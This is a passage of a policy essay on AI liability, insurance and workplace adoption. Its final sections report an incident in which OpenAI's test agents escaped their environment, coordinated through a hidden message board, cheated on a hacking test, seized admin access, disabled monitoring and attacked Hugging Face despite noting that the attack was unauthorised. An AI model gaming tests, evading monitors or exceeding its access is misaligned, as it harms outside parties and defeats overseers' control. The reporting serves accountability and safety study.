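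The winning bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney's payment brings the total to $44.7 million, less than the debt of more than $50 million reported in Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In an American bankruptcy, people with injury claims usually rank behind secured lenders, and the buyer can often take the business without its old liabilities. The chatbots can therefore stay online while people they have already harmed collect little or nothing.

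### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI has far more money than Character.AI, so the suits against it are a better test of what liability can do. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued that August. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o, the model he used, into one week to launch a day before Google's Gemini. They also allege that chief executive Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time.

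OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It also alleged that Adam had a mental illness before he used ChatGPT. Ramakrishnan (2026) cites these two filings but no trial or settlement in the case, so neither side had yet needed to prove its account.

Seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI on a single day in November 2025. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits, with many claims resembling those Meta had just settled. Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

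### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most of these cases depend on negligence, the most general claim in tort law, the body of law under which injured people sue for compensation. The plaintiff has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused the injury. Under strict liability, the company pays if its product caused the harm, however careful it was. Products liability mixes the two rules, but American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.

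Causation is the hardest part for the families to prove. They have to show that the company's carelessness contributed to the death, not only that the chatbot did. Even if a jury accepts that OpenAI should have tested GPT-4o for months, OpenAI could reply that longer testing would not have found the fault. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, argues that the opacity of AI models will often make the link between carelessness and harm very difficult to establish.

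Ramakrishnan answers that courts have relaxed the rule before, when it would have shut out a whole class of deserving victims. They did so for people with asbestos cancers, who could seldom prove which manufacturer's product had made them ill. When a company fails to warn of a danger, courts often presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), ruling that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

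These precedents would help the families, but the claim that courts will extend them to chatbots is only a prediction, and each settlement delays a ruling.

Negligence law also rarely compensates emotional injury alone, a harm that companion chatbots seem especially likely to cause. Ramakrishnan thinks a child would have no claim under existing negligence doctrine if a chatbot drew her into sexual conversations that left her severely distressed but physically unhurt. He wants courts to extend the duty of care to behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. He would also let a plaintiff reach a jury just by showing a clear malfunction, such as a model urging a user towards suicide. Otherwise families may need technical experts, many of whom used to work for the AI companies or depend on them for access to models.

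### When the company cannot pay

Strict liability can be the weaker rule when an accident would bankrupt the company, even though it appears to be the tougher one. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three safety regimes, which differ in price and in how much they reduce the risk. The table shows what each choice would cost, in millions of dollars, if the company cares only about money.

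| Safety regime | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected cost, strict liability | Company's cost if a court finds it careful | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | n/a | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 10 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 400 |

Under strict liability, the company loses $5 billion if the catastrophe happens, whatever precautions it took. It therefore chooses the basic regime, which costs it the least, at $60 million. Under negligence, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. If the courts would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, upgrading saves the company $10 million and halves the risk.

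The comprehensive regime would be best for society, but the company has no financial reason to adopt it under either rule. The regime costs $200 million, while the company's expected loss with no precautions is only $100 million. A court that required the comprehensive regime would do harm, because the company would go back to the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the better regimes, but by his own figures the incentive is too small for the comprehensive one unless managers also fear for their jobs and reputations.

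### Reasons not to look for risks

Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the fact is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" for governing frontier AI. It is inadequate because developers can go bankrupt, and perverse because it can discourage them from investigating the risks of their own models.

Lawsuits can discourage companies from studying the risks of their products. Research creates documents, and if the company sells the product anyway, a plaintiff can use them to show that the product is capable of the harm and that the company knew. Proof that the company knew can lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the company. A company that did not study the risk has fewer documents to hand over, as the history of Meta's research suggests. Makers of toxic chemicals have the same reason to avoid research, but regulators can order them to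 test. Ramakrishnan finds no comparable regime for AI, where developers also hold most of the knowledge about what their models can do.

Because victims must prove causation, liability can also encourage a company to release a model in a riskier way, by publishing its weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log how customers use it, but if it publishes the weights instead, the victim of a cyberattack will struggle to prove which model the attacker used. Liability can also make a company more reckless after an accident. If the company already expects a claim that would ruin it, it has little more to lose from further risks, and it may speed up dangerous work in the hope of earning enough to survive.

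In *The Wall Street Journal* in September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued for regulating AI through tort law and thought that more direct regulation might be premature. He now says that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, with independent inspectors to check that they do.

### The case for liability

Liability has the advantage of already existing. Victims can sue over harms that legislators did not foresee, and negligence law can reach cases that a narrower statute might miss, such as an AI agent that escapes from a test and attacks another company. Ramakrishnan himself defends it as the right foundation for the courts' role.

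Lawsuits also bring out information. Lawyers can demand internal documents, and the prospect of punitive damages gives them a reason to look for the worst ones. In the car industry, private suits have helped start safety recalls. Several studies have found that companies fear the harm a lawsuit does to their reputation more than the money they might have to pay. The Raine family's claims about a rushed launch hurt OpenAI's reputation whether or not a jury awards damages.

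Ignorance is not a safe defence either. OpenAI's answer to the Raines relies heavily on the tests it ran, and a company that had run none would have little to show a jury. This weakens Ramakrishnan's objection but does not remove it. Liability gives a company good reason to run the tests a jury would expect, but less reason to look for the unfamiliar risks that matter most for frontier models, because it might find one it cannot fix.

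Legislatures could improve the incentive. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against a developer that failed to look for the harm it caused, or that did not employ independent investigators. He would also consider making directors personally liable after some catastrophes, since the company's bankruptcy would otherwise protect them. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could have led to a catastrophe, so that the company pays for the larger risk while it still has money. This is a clever answer to the bankruptcy problem, but it requires a court to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and it works only if a smaller accident comes first.

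### Insurance as a price on risk

Insurance could make a company pay for a risk before anyone is hurt. In the earlier example, a $50 million precaution reduced the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. If the company had to insure the whole loss, the precaution would cut a premium that just covered expected claims from $100 million to $20 million, saving more than the precaution cost. The insurer would also have reason to inspect the company and study what prevents accidents, as car insurers do through the IIHS.

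However, a company with only $1 billion to lose has little reason to buy $10 billion of insurance, so the law would have to require it. An insurer would also have to be willing to sell it.

Many insurers have instead tried to avoid AI risks. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including those that protect company directors. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. AIG and Great American also asked regulators for permission to offer exclusions, although AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use them.

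Other insurers have started to sell cover specifically for AI. In April 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The policy pays when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, combines insurance with audits of AI agents against its own safety standard. Supporters of insurance hope for this kind of private inspection.

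These policies mainly serve businesses that sell or use AI tools. Such businesses have reason to want them because, as Steep points out in *Unlimited Liability*, AI vendors usually disclaim liability for their models' errors and leave customers with the risk. A policy that covers a drop in a model's accuracy would do little to help a family like the Raines, and even less to protect against a catastrophe.

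Catastrophes are hard to insure because insurers lack a record of past losses and because the losses are correlated, so many customers claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses against an AI failure that would cost each of them $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of happening to each in a given year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost always face between 70 and 130, which it can pay with $130 million.

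Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and the only danger is a flaw that would make it fail everywhere at once. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but each year there is a 99 per cent chance of no claims and a 1 per cent chance of $10 billion in claims. Such a failure would bankrupt an insurer that held $130 million. Selling more policies makes independent risks easier to predict, but it makes this problem worse. Steep warns that thousands of businesses already depend on the same few models. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an error by an AI provider that caused 10,000 losses at once.

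The nuclear industry could not get full private insurance either. In 1957 the United States Congress required operators of large reactors to carry private insurance, promised public money for damage above that amount, and capped the operators' liability. A similar scheme for AI would ensure that victims of a disaster received some compensation. But the cap would also limit what a developer stood to lose, so the scheme would need safety inspections like those reactor operators face.

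## How fast workplaces take up generative AI

Compulsory insurance, safety inspections and new liability rules take years to set up, so the argument for relying on markets and policy depends on AI spreading slowly enough for these measures to be in place in time. Its supporters tend to merge three claims: that AI spreads slowly through the economy, that slow spread gives institutions time to act, and that people therefore determine the outcome when they deploy AI, whatever happened during development.

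The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is changing the labour market slowly, and cites average economic growth and unemployment below 5 per cent. But as Kapoor and Narayanan report in their 2026 essay, he disagrees with them about risk and thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

### Why electrification took forty years

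The usual precedent for slow adoption is electrification, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. The big productivity gains came in the 1920s.

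A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. The machines had to stand within reach of the shaft, and the whole system kept turning even when only a few machines were in use. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. They gained far more once they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them in a lighter single-storey building, and switch off idle ones.

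Factory owners had good reason to wait because their old buildings still made money. A new layout also required new ways of organising work, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that factories could develop these only by experiment. Workers gained autonomy, and employers had to change how they hired and trained them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adopting AI to require the same kind of trial and error, because much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten and each organisation may have to learn separately how to use the technology.

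The comparison with electrification is weak because a factory owner had to buy motors and put up a building, whereas an office worker with a web browser can start using AI the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to AI is different from using it, since people still have to change their habits and learn which errors to watch for. That is true, but most offices don't need anything like the construction that slowed factories down. Electrification is therefore better evidence that there will be a lag than that the lag will last forty years.

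### Diffusion and national power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that diffusion also decides which countries become powerful. He thinks it matters more how widely a country uses general-purpose technologies, which improve many industries, as electricity and the computer did, than whether it leads in new industries. An older theory holds that countries become great powers by dominating new industries such as cotton, chemicals or electronics and collecting the profits. On Ding's theory, a country benefits most if it trains large numbers of ordinary engineers, even if its rivals have the most brilliant inventors.

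Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain's rivals had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and repair iron machinery. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, yet it was the United States that overtook Britain. American firms had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries, and American colleges trained mechanical engineers in large numbers. By the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected its economy to overtake America's. Ding argues that America stayed ahead because its companies in other industries adopted computers faster than Japan's, helped by a larger supply of software engineers.

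Three cases cannot rule out other explanations. The United States also had a huge domestic market and plentiful raw materials, and Japan's growth slowed after a property and share bubble burst around 1990. The economic historian Alexander Field asked in *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* (2008) whether the idea of a general-purpose technology is useful at all. Scholars usually identify such technologies in hindsight, which makes it easy to choose the ones that fit.

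AI may also weaken the mechanism Ding describes. If a shortage of engineers slows diffusion, AI that can do part of an engineer's work could ease the shortage, and a lead in invention might then be worth more than in the past. Ding's theory also concerns power between countries, and a country could use AI in every office while renting all of it from two or three companies.

### How much work AI assists

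In August 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming ran the first nationally representative American survey of generative AI adoption, with about 5,000 respondents. They reported in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that 39.4 per cent of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Adoption of personal computers had reached only 20 per cent three years after the first mass-market model.

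Most people used it lightly, however. Only 10.6 per cent of workers used it every working day, and Bick and colleagues estimated that it assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all work hours. To estimate the effect on output, they assumed that AI made people 25 per cent more productive at the tasks it assisted, the median result of five randomised trials.

Of every 1,000 hours that Americans work, AI assists 5 at the low estimate and 35 at the high estimate. If each assisted hour produces as much as 1.25 hours without AI, the gain is equivalent to between 1.25 and 8.75 extra hours of work, or 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. Bick and colleagues advised caution about this result because it assumes that small trials represent ordinary work.

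Narayanan and Kapoor used these low figures as evidence that adoption was slower than it looked. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, in the version published in *Management Science* in 2026, now estimates that AI assisted between 1 and 7 per cent of work hours in late 2024, twice the original range. The same arithmetic would then give a gain of 0.25 to 1.75 per cent.

Use has also grown. The survey now runs every quarter. Its latest results appear in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and the data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database.

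| Americans aged 18 to 64 | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% (August 2024) | 62% (May 2026) |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33% (August 2024) | 45% (May 2026) |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Share of work hours that AI assists | 4.1% (around the end of 2024) | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) |
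| Share of work hours that AI saves | 1.4% (fourth quarter of 2024) | 2.2% (second quarter of 2026) |

If AI assists 6.3 per cent of work hours and raises productivity in those hours by 25 per cent, overall productivity rises by about 1.6 per cent. Workers' own estimates of the time they save imply a gain of 2.2 per cent. American labour productivity has typically grown by about 2 per cent a year. By either estimate, generative AI therefore added roughly one year's typical growth in the three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, which is substantial for a new technology but not transformative.

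Both figures could be wrong in either direction. Workers have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, and an employer gains nothing if they spend the saved time on something other than work. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, from the St. Louis Fed, warns that the gains might not show up in productivity statistics immediately. But a survey of workers can also miss a task that a company has automated completely, because nobody is left doing it.

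User numbers are a poor guide to how far companies have reorganised their work. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, which makes uptake look much more dramatic, but that figure counts someone who asks for one recipe a week the same as a programmer who uses AI all day. It does show how many people a fault in the product could reach.

### Why use is wide but shallow

The St. Louis Fed's economists also asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their main tasks they did with AI. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least one worker in five used it. But fewer than 3 per cent of tasks were done with AI by more than half of the people who do them. In computing jobs, nearly everyone used AI, but for different parts of the work.

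Rules and the consequences of mistakes explain some of the gaps. Based on tasks alone, researchers would expect 61 per cent of medical secretaries to use AI, but only 16.8 per cent do. The economists found similarly low use in prescribing treatment and in checking documents for compliance, where privacy rules and the consequences of errors matter most. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Because regulation causes part of the delay, a government that relaxed the rules in response to slow adoption could make AI spread faster.

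Management matters too. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent of workers whose employer encouraged them to use generative AI did so, against 7 per cent of those who reported no encouragement. Some of that gap must arise because companies encourage AI where it is already useful. But Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also found that management practices and employer encouragement were closely linked to differences in adoption within and between countries. In France, two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees reported using generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions, according to Genre and Parpais's survey of about 7,000 such firms for the Banque de France. The firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years.

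The models' own limits are another cause. Narayanan and Kapoor say the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably is a major barrier to building useful agents. Booking travel or answering customers is far less dangerous than driving, but mistakes are still serious enough to make it hard for agents to learn on the job.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warned in April 2025 that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, are a poor measure of usefulness at work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but the score was a poor guide to its ability to practise law because the exam tests subject knowledge more than practical skills. It is easy to test whether a model sorts legal requests correctly by area of law. Automating the preparation of legal filings would change the profession far more, but that work is much harder to score because it takes judgement. Models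 have improved since then, but a company still has to try a model on its own work to learn how useful it is.

### Young workers

Averages can hide a large effect on a small group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed employment at American firms that use the payroll company ADP, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how far AI could do or speed up their tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The economists put the shortfall at 19 per cent, because the exposed occupations had 89 young workers in June 2026 for every 100 at the start, compared with 110 in the others.

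They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of job losses across the economy. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap among young workers opened mainly because employers hired fewer of them, and it was largest in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than help with them.

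Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not say that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller when they control for education and larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Higher interest rates are a common alternative explanation, since they hit technology firms hard. But the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when the economists exclude technology firms and computer occupations. AI is therefore a plausible cause of at least part of the gap.

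A French study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), found a similar pattern using different data, which combined administrative hiring records with a survey of companies' AI use. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 per cent between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations, against 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the study covered more than 1,500 occupations and that the gap narrows with age.

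However, the number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23 per cent for young people in the most exposed occupations and by 6 per cent in the least exposed. Firms that used AI intensively had about as many employees as other firms. Employers often hire to replace people who leave, so some of the fall in hiring may have come from workers staying in their jobs. AI could still have caused both declines if people in exposed jobs are afraid to look for another one.

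Generative AI may not shut young people out of work everywhere. In Norway, 35 per cent of workers used it at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe and more than twice the European Union average. If heavy use were enough to shut young people out, the effect should have appeared there early. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers used three methods to compare occupations exposed to AI with those that are not, and found no evidence that AI made young workers particularly vulnerable. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concludes that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

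If AI caused the American gap, it has harmed young people without any product failing. An employer that hires three graduates instead of five breaks no law, and the two who miss out will probably never know that AI was the reason. They have nobody to sue and little leverage over the firms concerned, and customers don't punish the employer. Some writers expect automation to leave most workers with little leverage too.

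### Whether slow spread gives institutions time

Institutions can use time to respond to a problem only once they notice it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had unusually fast data, but they first documented the gap among young workers in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The gap was already 15 per cent by their current measure. Economists still disagree about its cause, so a legislature that waited for agreement before changing training or unemployment policy would have to wait longer.

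An institution must also be able to act faster than the technology spreads. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the American government hire more technical staff, simplify its purchasing of AI and modernise its digital systems. It also recommends building capacity outside the federal government in case adoption there stays slow. The bureaucratic obstacles that slow adoption in a hospital or bank can also slow its regulator, in which case the slow adoption gives the regulator no extra time.

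Slow adoption also does not mean that failures will be slow. Automated trading spread through stock markets over many years, but in the Flash Crash of May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it as a case in which regulators responded well, because new curbs followed, including circuit breakers that halt trading. But those curbs came only after the crash, and the safeguard that helped during it was already in place. American regulators found in their joint report that prices steadied just after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

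Slow adoption does help regulators in some cases. California's regulators took robotaxis off the road while few people depended on them. It also helped that the crashes were visible at once. The harms of social media were harder to see. Meta reached its settlement with the states almost twenty years after Facebook launched News Feed, so a lack of time was not the main obstacle.

### Why attackers need not wait

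Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers avoid most of the obstacles that delay companies in adopting AI. A criminal doesn't need to get approval from a purchasing department or legal team, reassure customers, or connect a model to old software, and can ignore privacy rules.

Attackers can also tolerate far more errors. If a hospital uses AI to write 10,000 prescriptions and 99.9 per cent are right, the other ten could injure patients, so the hospital has good reason to hold back. A fraudster who sends 10,000 AI-written messages can fail 99.9 per cent of the time and still find ten victims, and he loses almost nothing on the failures. Unreliability, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as one of the main obstacles to adoption, therefore hardly slows this kind of crime. It matters more in attacks that a single mistake would expose.

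Slow diffusion can even make matters worse, because most defenders are organisations. A hospital that needs months to approve a new security tool may face attackers who started using the same model on the day of its release. A capability that favours defenders in the long run can therefore favour attackers until defenders adopt it.

Some outcomes do not depend on how fast workplaces adopt AI. For misuse, the decisive event may be a model's release or theft, when few ordinary organisations have used it. AI companies can also use their models for AI research before any customer has access to them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this. They write that voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare for new capabilities. Such testing has to happen while the developer still holds the model, and the testing itself can go wrong.

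## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and attacked outside systems, mostly those of Hugging Face. More than 18 million developers use Hugging Face's platform to share AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that, according to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not intend to release. Slow adoption offered no protection, because the attack happened without any hospital, bank or office having adopted the model.

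OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it will need on release. In ExploitGym, the test that went wrong, an agent must break into a piece of software and submit a hidden string of characters as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

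Most of the agents had already obtained the right string by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked, so that they could pass anyway. OpenAI's version of the program did not check the method, so the attack did not improve their scores.

### From the first warning to the shutdown

OpenAI had signs of trouble more than six weeks before the attack. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs most of the following sequence from the company's disclosures.

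| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet and a message board, neither of which the company had allowed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert reveals that agents have administrator access to an internal OpenAI system |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after partial repairs |
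| 10–13 July | About 700 agents take part in the attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to the cause, and it announces its involvement |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models, stops training, and finds one last version still running |

OpenAI blames part of the delay on poor communication. Another team had noticed the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the alert of 5 July did not know about it or understand why it mattered. That may explain why nobody asked what the agents were saying to each other, but not why the company restarted the tests two days later, when it had just found that agents had administrator access to one of its systems.

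OpenAI took days longer than Hugging Face to learn that its own models were behind the attack, KQED reported. Hugging Face had already found the intruders and locked them out without help. By then the agents had run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They had also obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI said its customers' data and its services were unaffected.

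METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. It also found that about 700 of them joined the attack. Earlier accounts had put the number at one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

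METR's investigation covered only the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It left out the earlier incidents in training, the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and could remove non-public information from their report.

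METR also discloses in a footnote that its investigators worried a report on a serious incident might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an inspector with a legal right of entry would not need companies to be willing to invite them back.

### Other failures in testing

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its test runs and disclosed three intrusions that it had not noticed at the time. According to Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), the company said that the test environments had not been sealed because of a misunderstanding. Meta made a similar disclosure in August. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes another case, in which an agent running Anthropic's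 Claude tried to manipulate people during cybersecurity testing that Britain's AI Security Institute had permitted.

Nguyen and colleagues count at least a dozen other security incidents involving OpenAI that outside researchers or the affected companies have disclosed. Kapoor and Narayanan mention one in which OpenAI's agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. California alleges that OpenAI officials told the state about more than 80 losses of control during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Nobody outside OpenAI knows how serious most of these were.

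Because the problem appeared at several companies, it is harder to blame on careless management at one of them. OpenAI makes this point in its defence, saying that California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. But if several competitors neglect the same precautions, it is more likely that competition gave no company enough reason to take them.

### Why basic precautions were missing

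OpenAI already had some of the safeguards that could have stopped the attack, including software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. OpenAI used the software on many training runs and most of the coding agents used inside the company, but not on these tests. It later ran the software on the records and concluded that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

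Customers, by contrast, got strong protection. OpenAI found that running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Market incentives may well explain this difference, since a chatbot that hacked its users' suppliers would lose sales, while the prototype had no buyers to lose.

Part of this has a more innocent explanation. A test of dangerous abilities has to remove some safeguards, or it will measure the safeguards instead of the model. This is a fair reason to leave out the ChatGPT instructions, but not to leave out a monitor, which can watch a test without changing the result.

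In terms of the earlier example of the $50 million precaution, OpenAI's own share of the likely loss was small. Hugging Face had to find the intruders and repair its systems, and OpenAI's customers had no fault to complain about. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office objected that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from "OpenAI's unsafe experiments". Stopping the tests in May or June, however, would certainly have delayed OpenAI, to guard against a breach that might never happen.

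California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) cites the incident in a broader argument that competition is bringing AI into use faster than people can control it. The quick restart on 7 July fits that account, but a simpler explanation is that staff misjudged a danger they had never met before.

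Misjudgement must have played some part, because the incident set back OpenAI's own work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. If OpenAI had foreseen these setbacks, it would have switched on a monitor it already had. They could not make it more careful beforehand, because the people with the power to stop the tests did not foresee them.

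### What OpenAI has paid

The delay to its research is the main commercial harm that OpenAI has described. Its account mentions no lost customers. The delay is not clearly a market penalty, since OpenAI imposed it on itself and also cited the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model as a reason for tighter safeguards.

Hugging Face has been conciliatory, although it has the most cause for complaint. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, credited OpenAI with cooperating, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme that supplies models for cyber defence. But Delangue wants consequences for such attacks and compulsory public reporting of them, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*.

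Most of the outside pressure has come from public authorities. In August, a coalition of American states demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it met certain conditions, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Alabama opened its own investigation, and by November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several other states were also inquiring.

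California sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the company's practices are a public nuisance and that it deceived the public about its safeguards. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the state.

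California also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, less than the value of the free computing METR used to investigate the incident. The total could be far larger if the court counted each person OpenAI misled. Still, the orders and the claim on profits are the parts of the suit most likely to change OpenAI's behavior.

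The suit came four months after the attack. California's DMV was able to bar Waymo's cars from freeways within six days of the Route 101 incident because the cars needed its permission to drive there. OpenAI needed no comparable permit to run its tests, so state officials could demand that it stop but had to ask a judge to force it to.

The suit also illustrates Ramakrishnan's warning that liability can penalize a company for investigating its own risks. California's evidence includes OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as OpenAI's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. But the state also complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little beyond public material and withheld details of other incidents. As long as disclosure is mostly voluntary, a company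 whose reports are quoted in a complaint has reason to publish fewer of them. The compulsory reporting that Delangue proposes would leave it less freedom to do so.

### A failure of alignment or of security

Many AI safety researchers see the incident mainly as an alignment failure, because the models were willing to attack another company to pass a test. OpenAI's investigation provides good evidence for this view. It found that elaborate cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the prototype, and that training then reinforced the cheating. Some agents wrote in their chain of thought that the attack was probably unauthorised, but joined it anyway.

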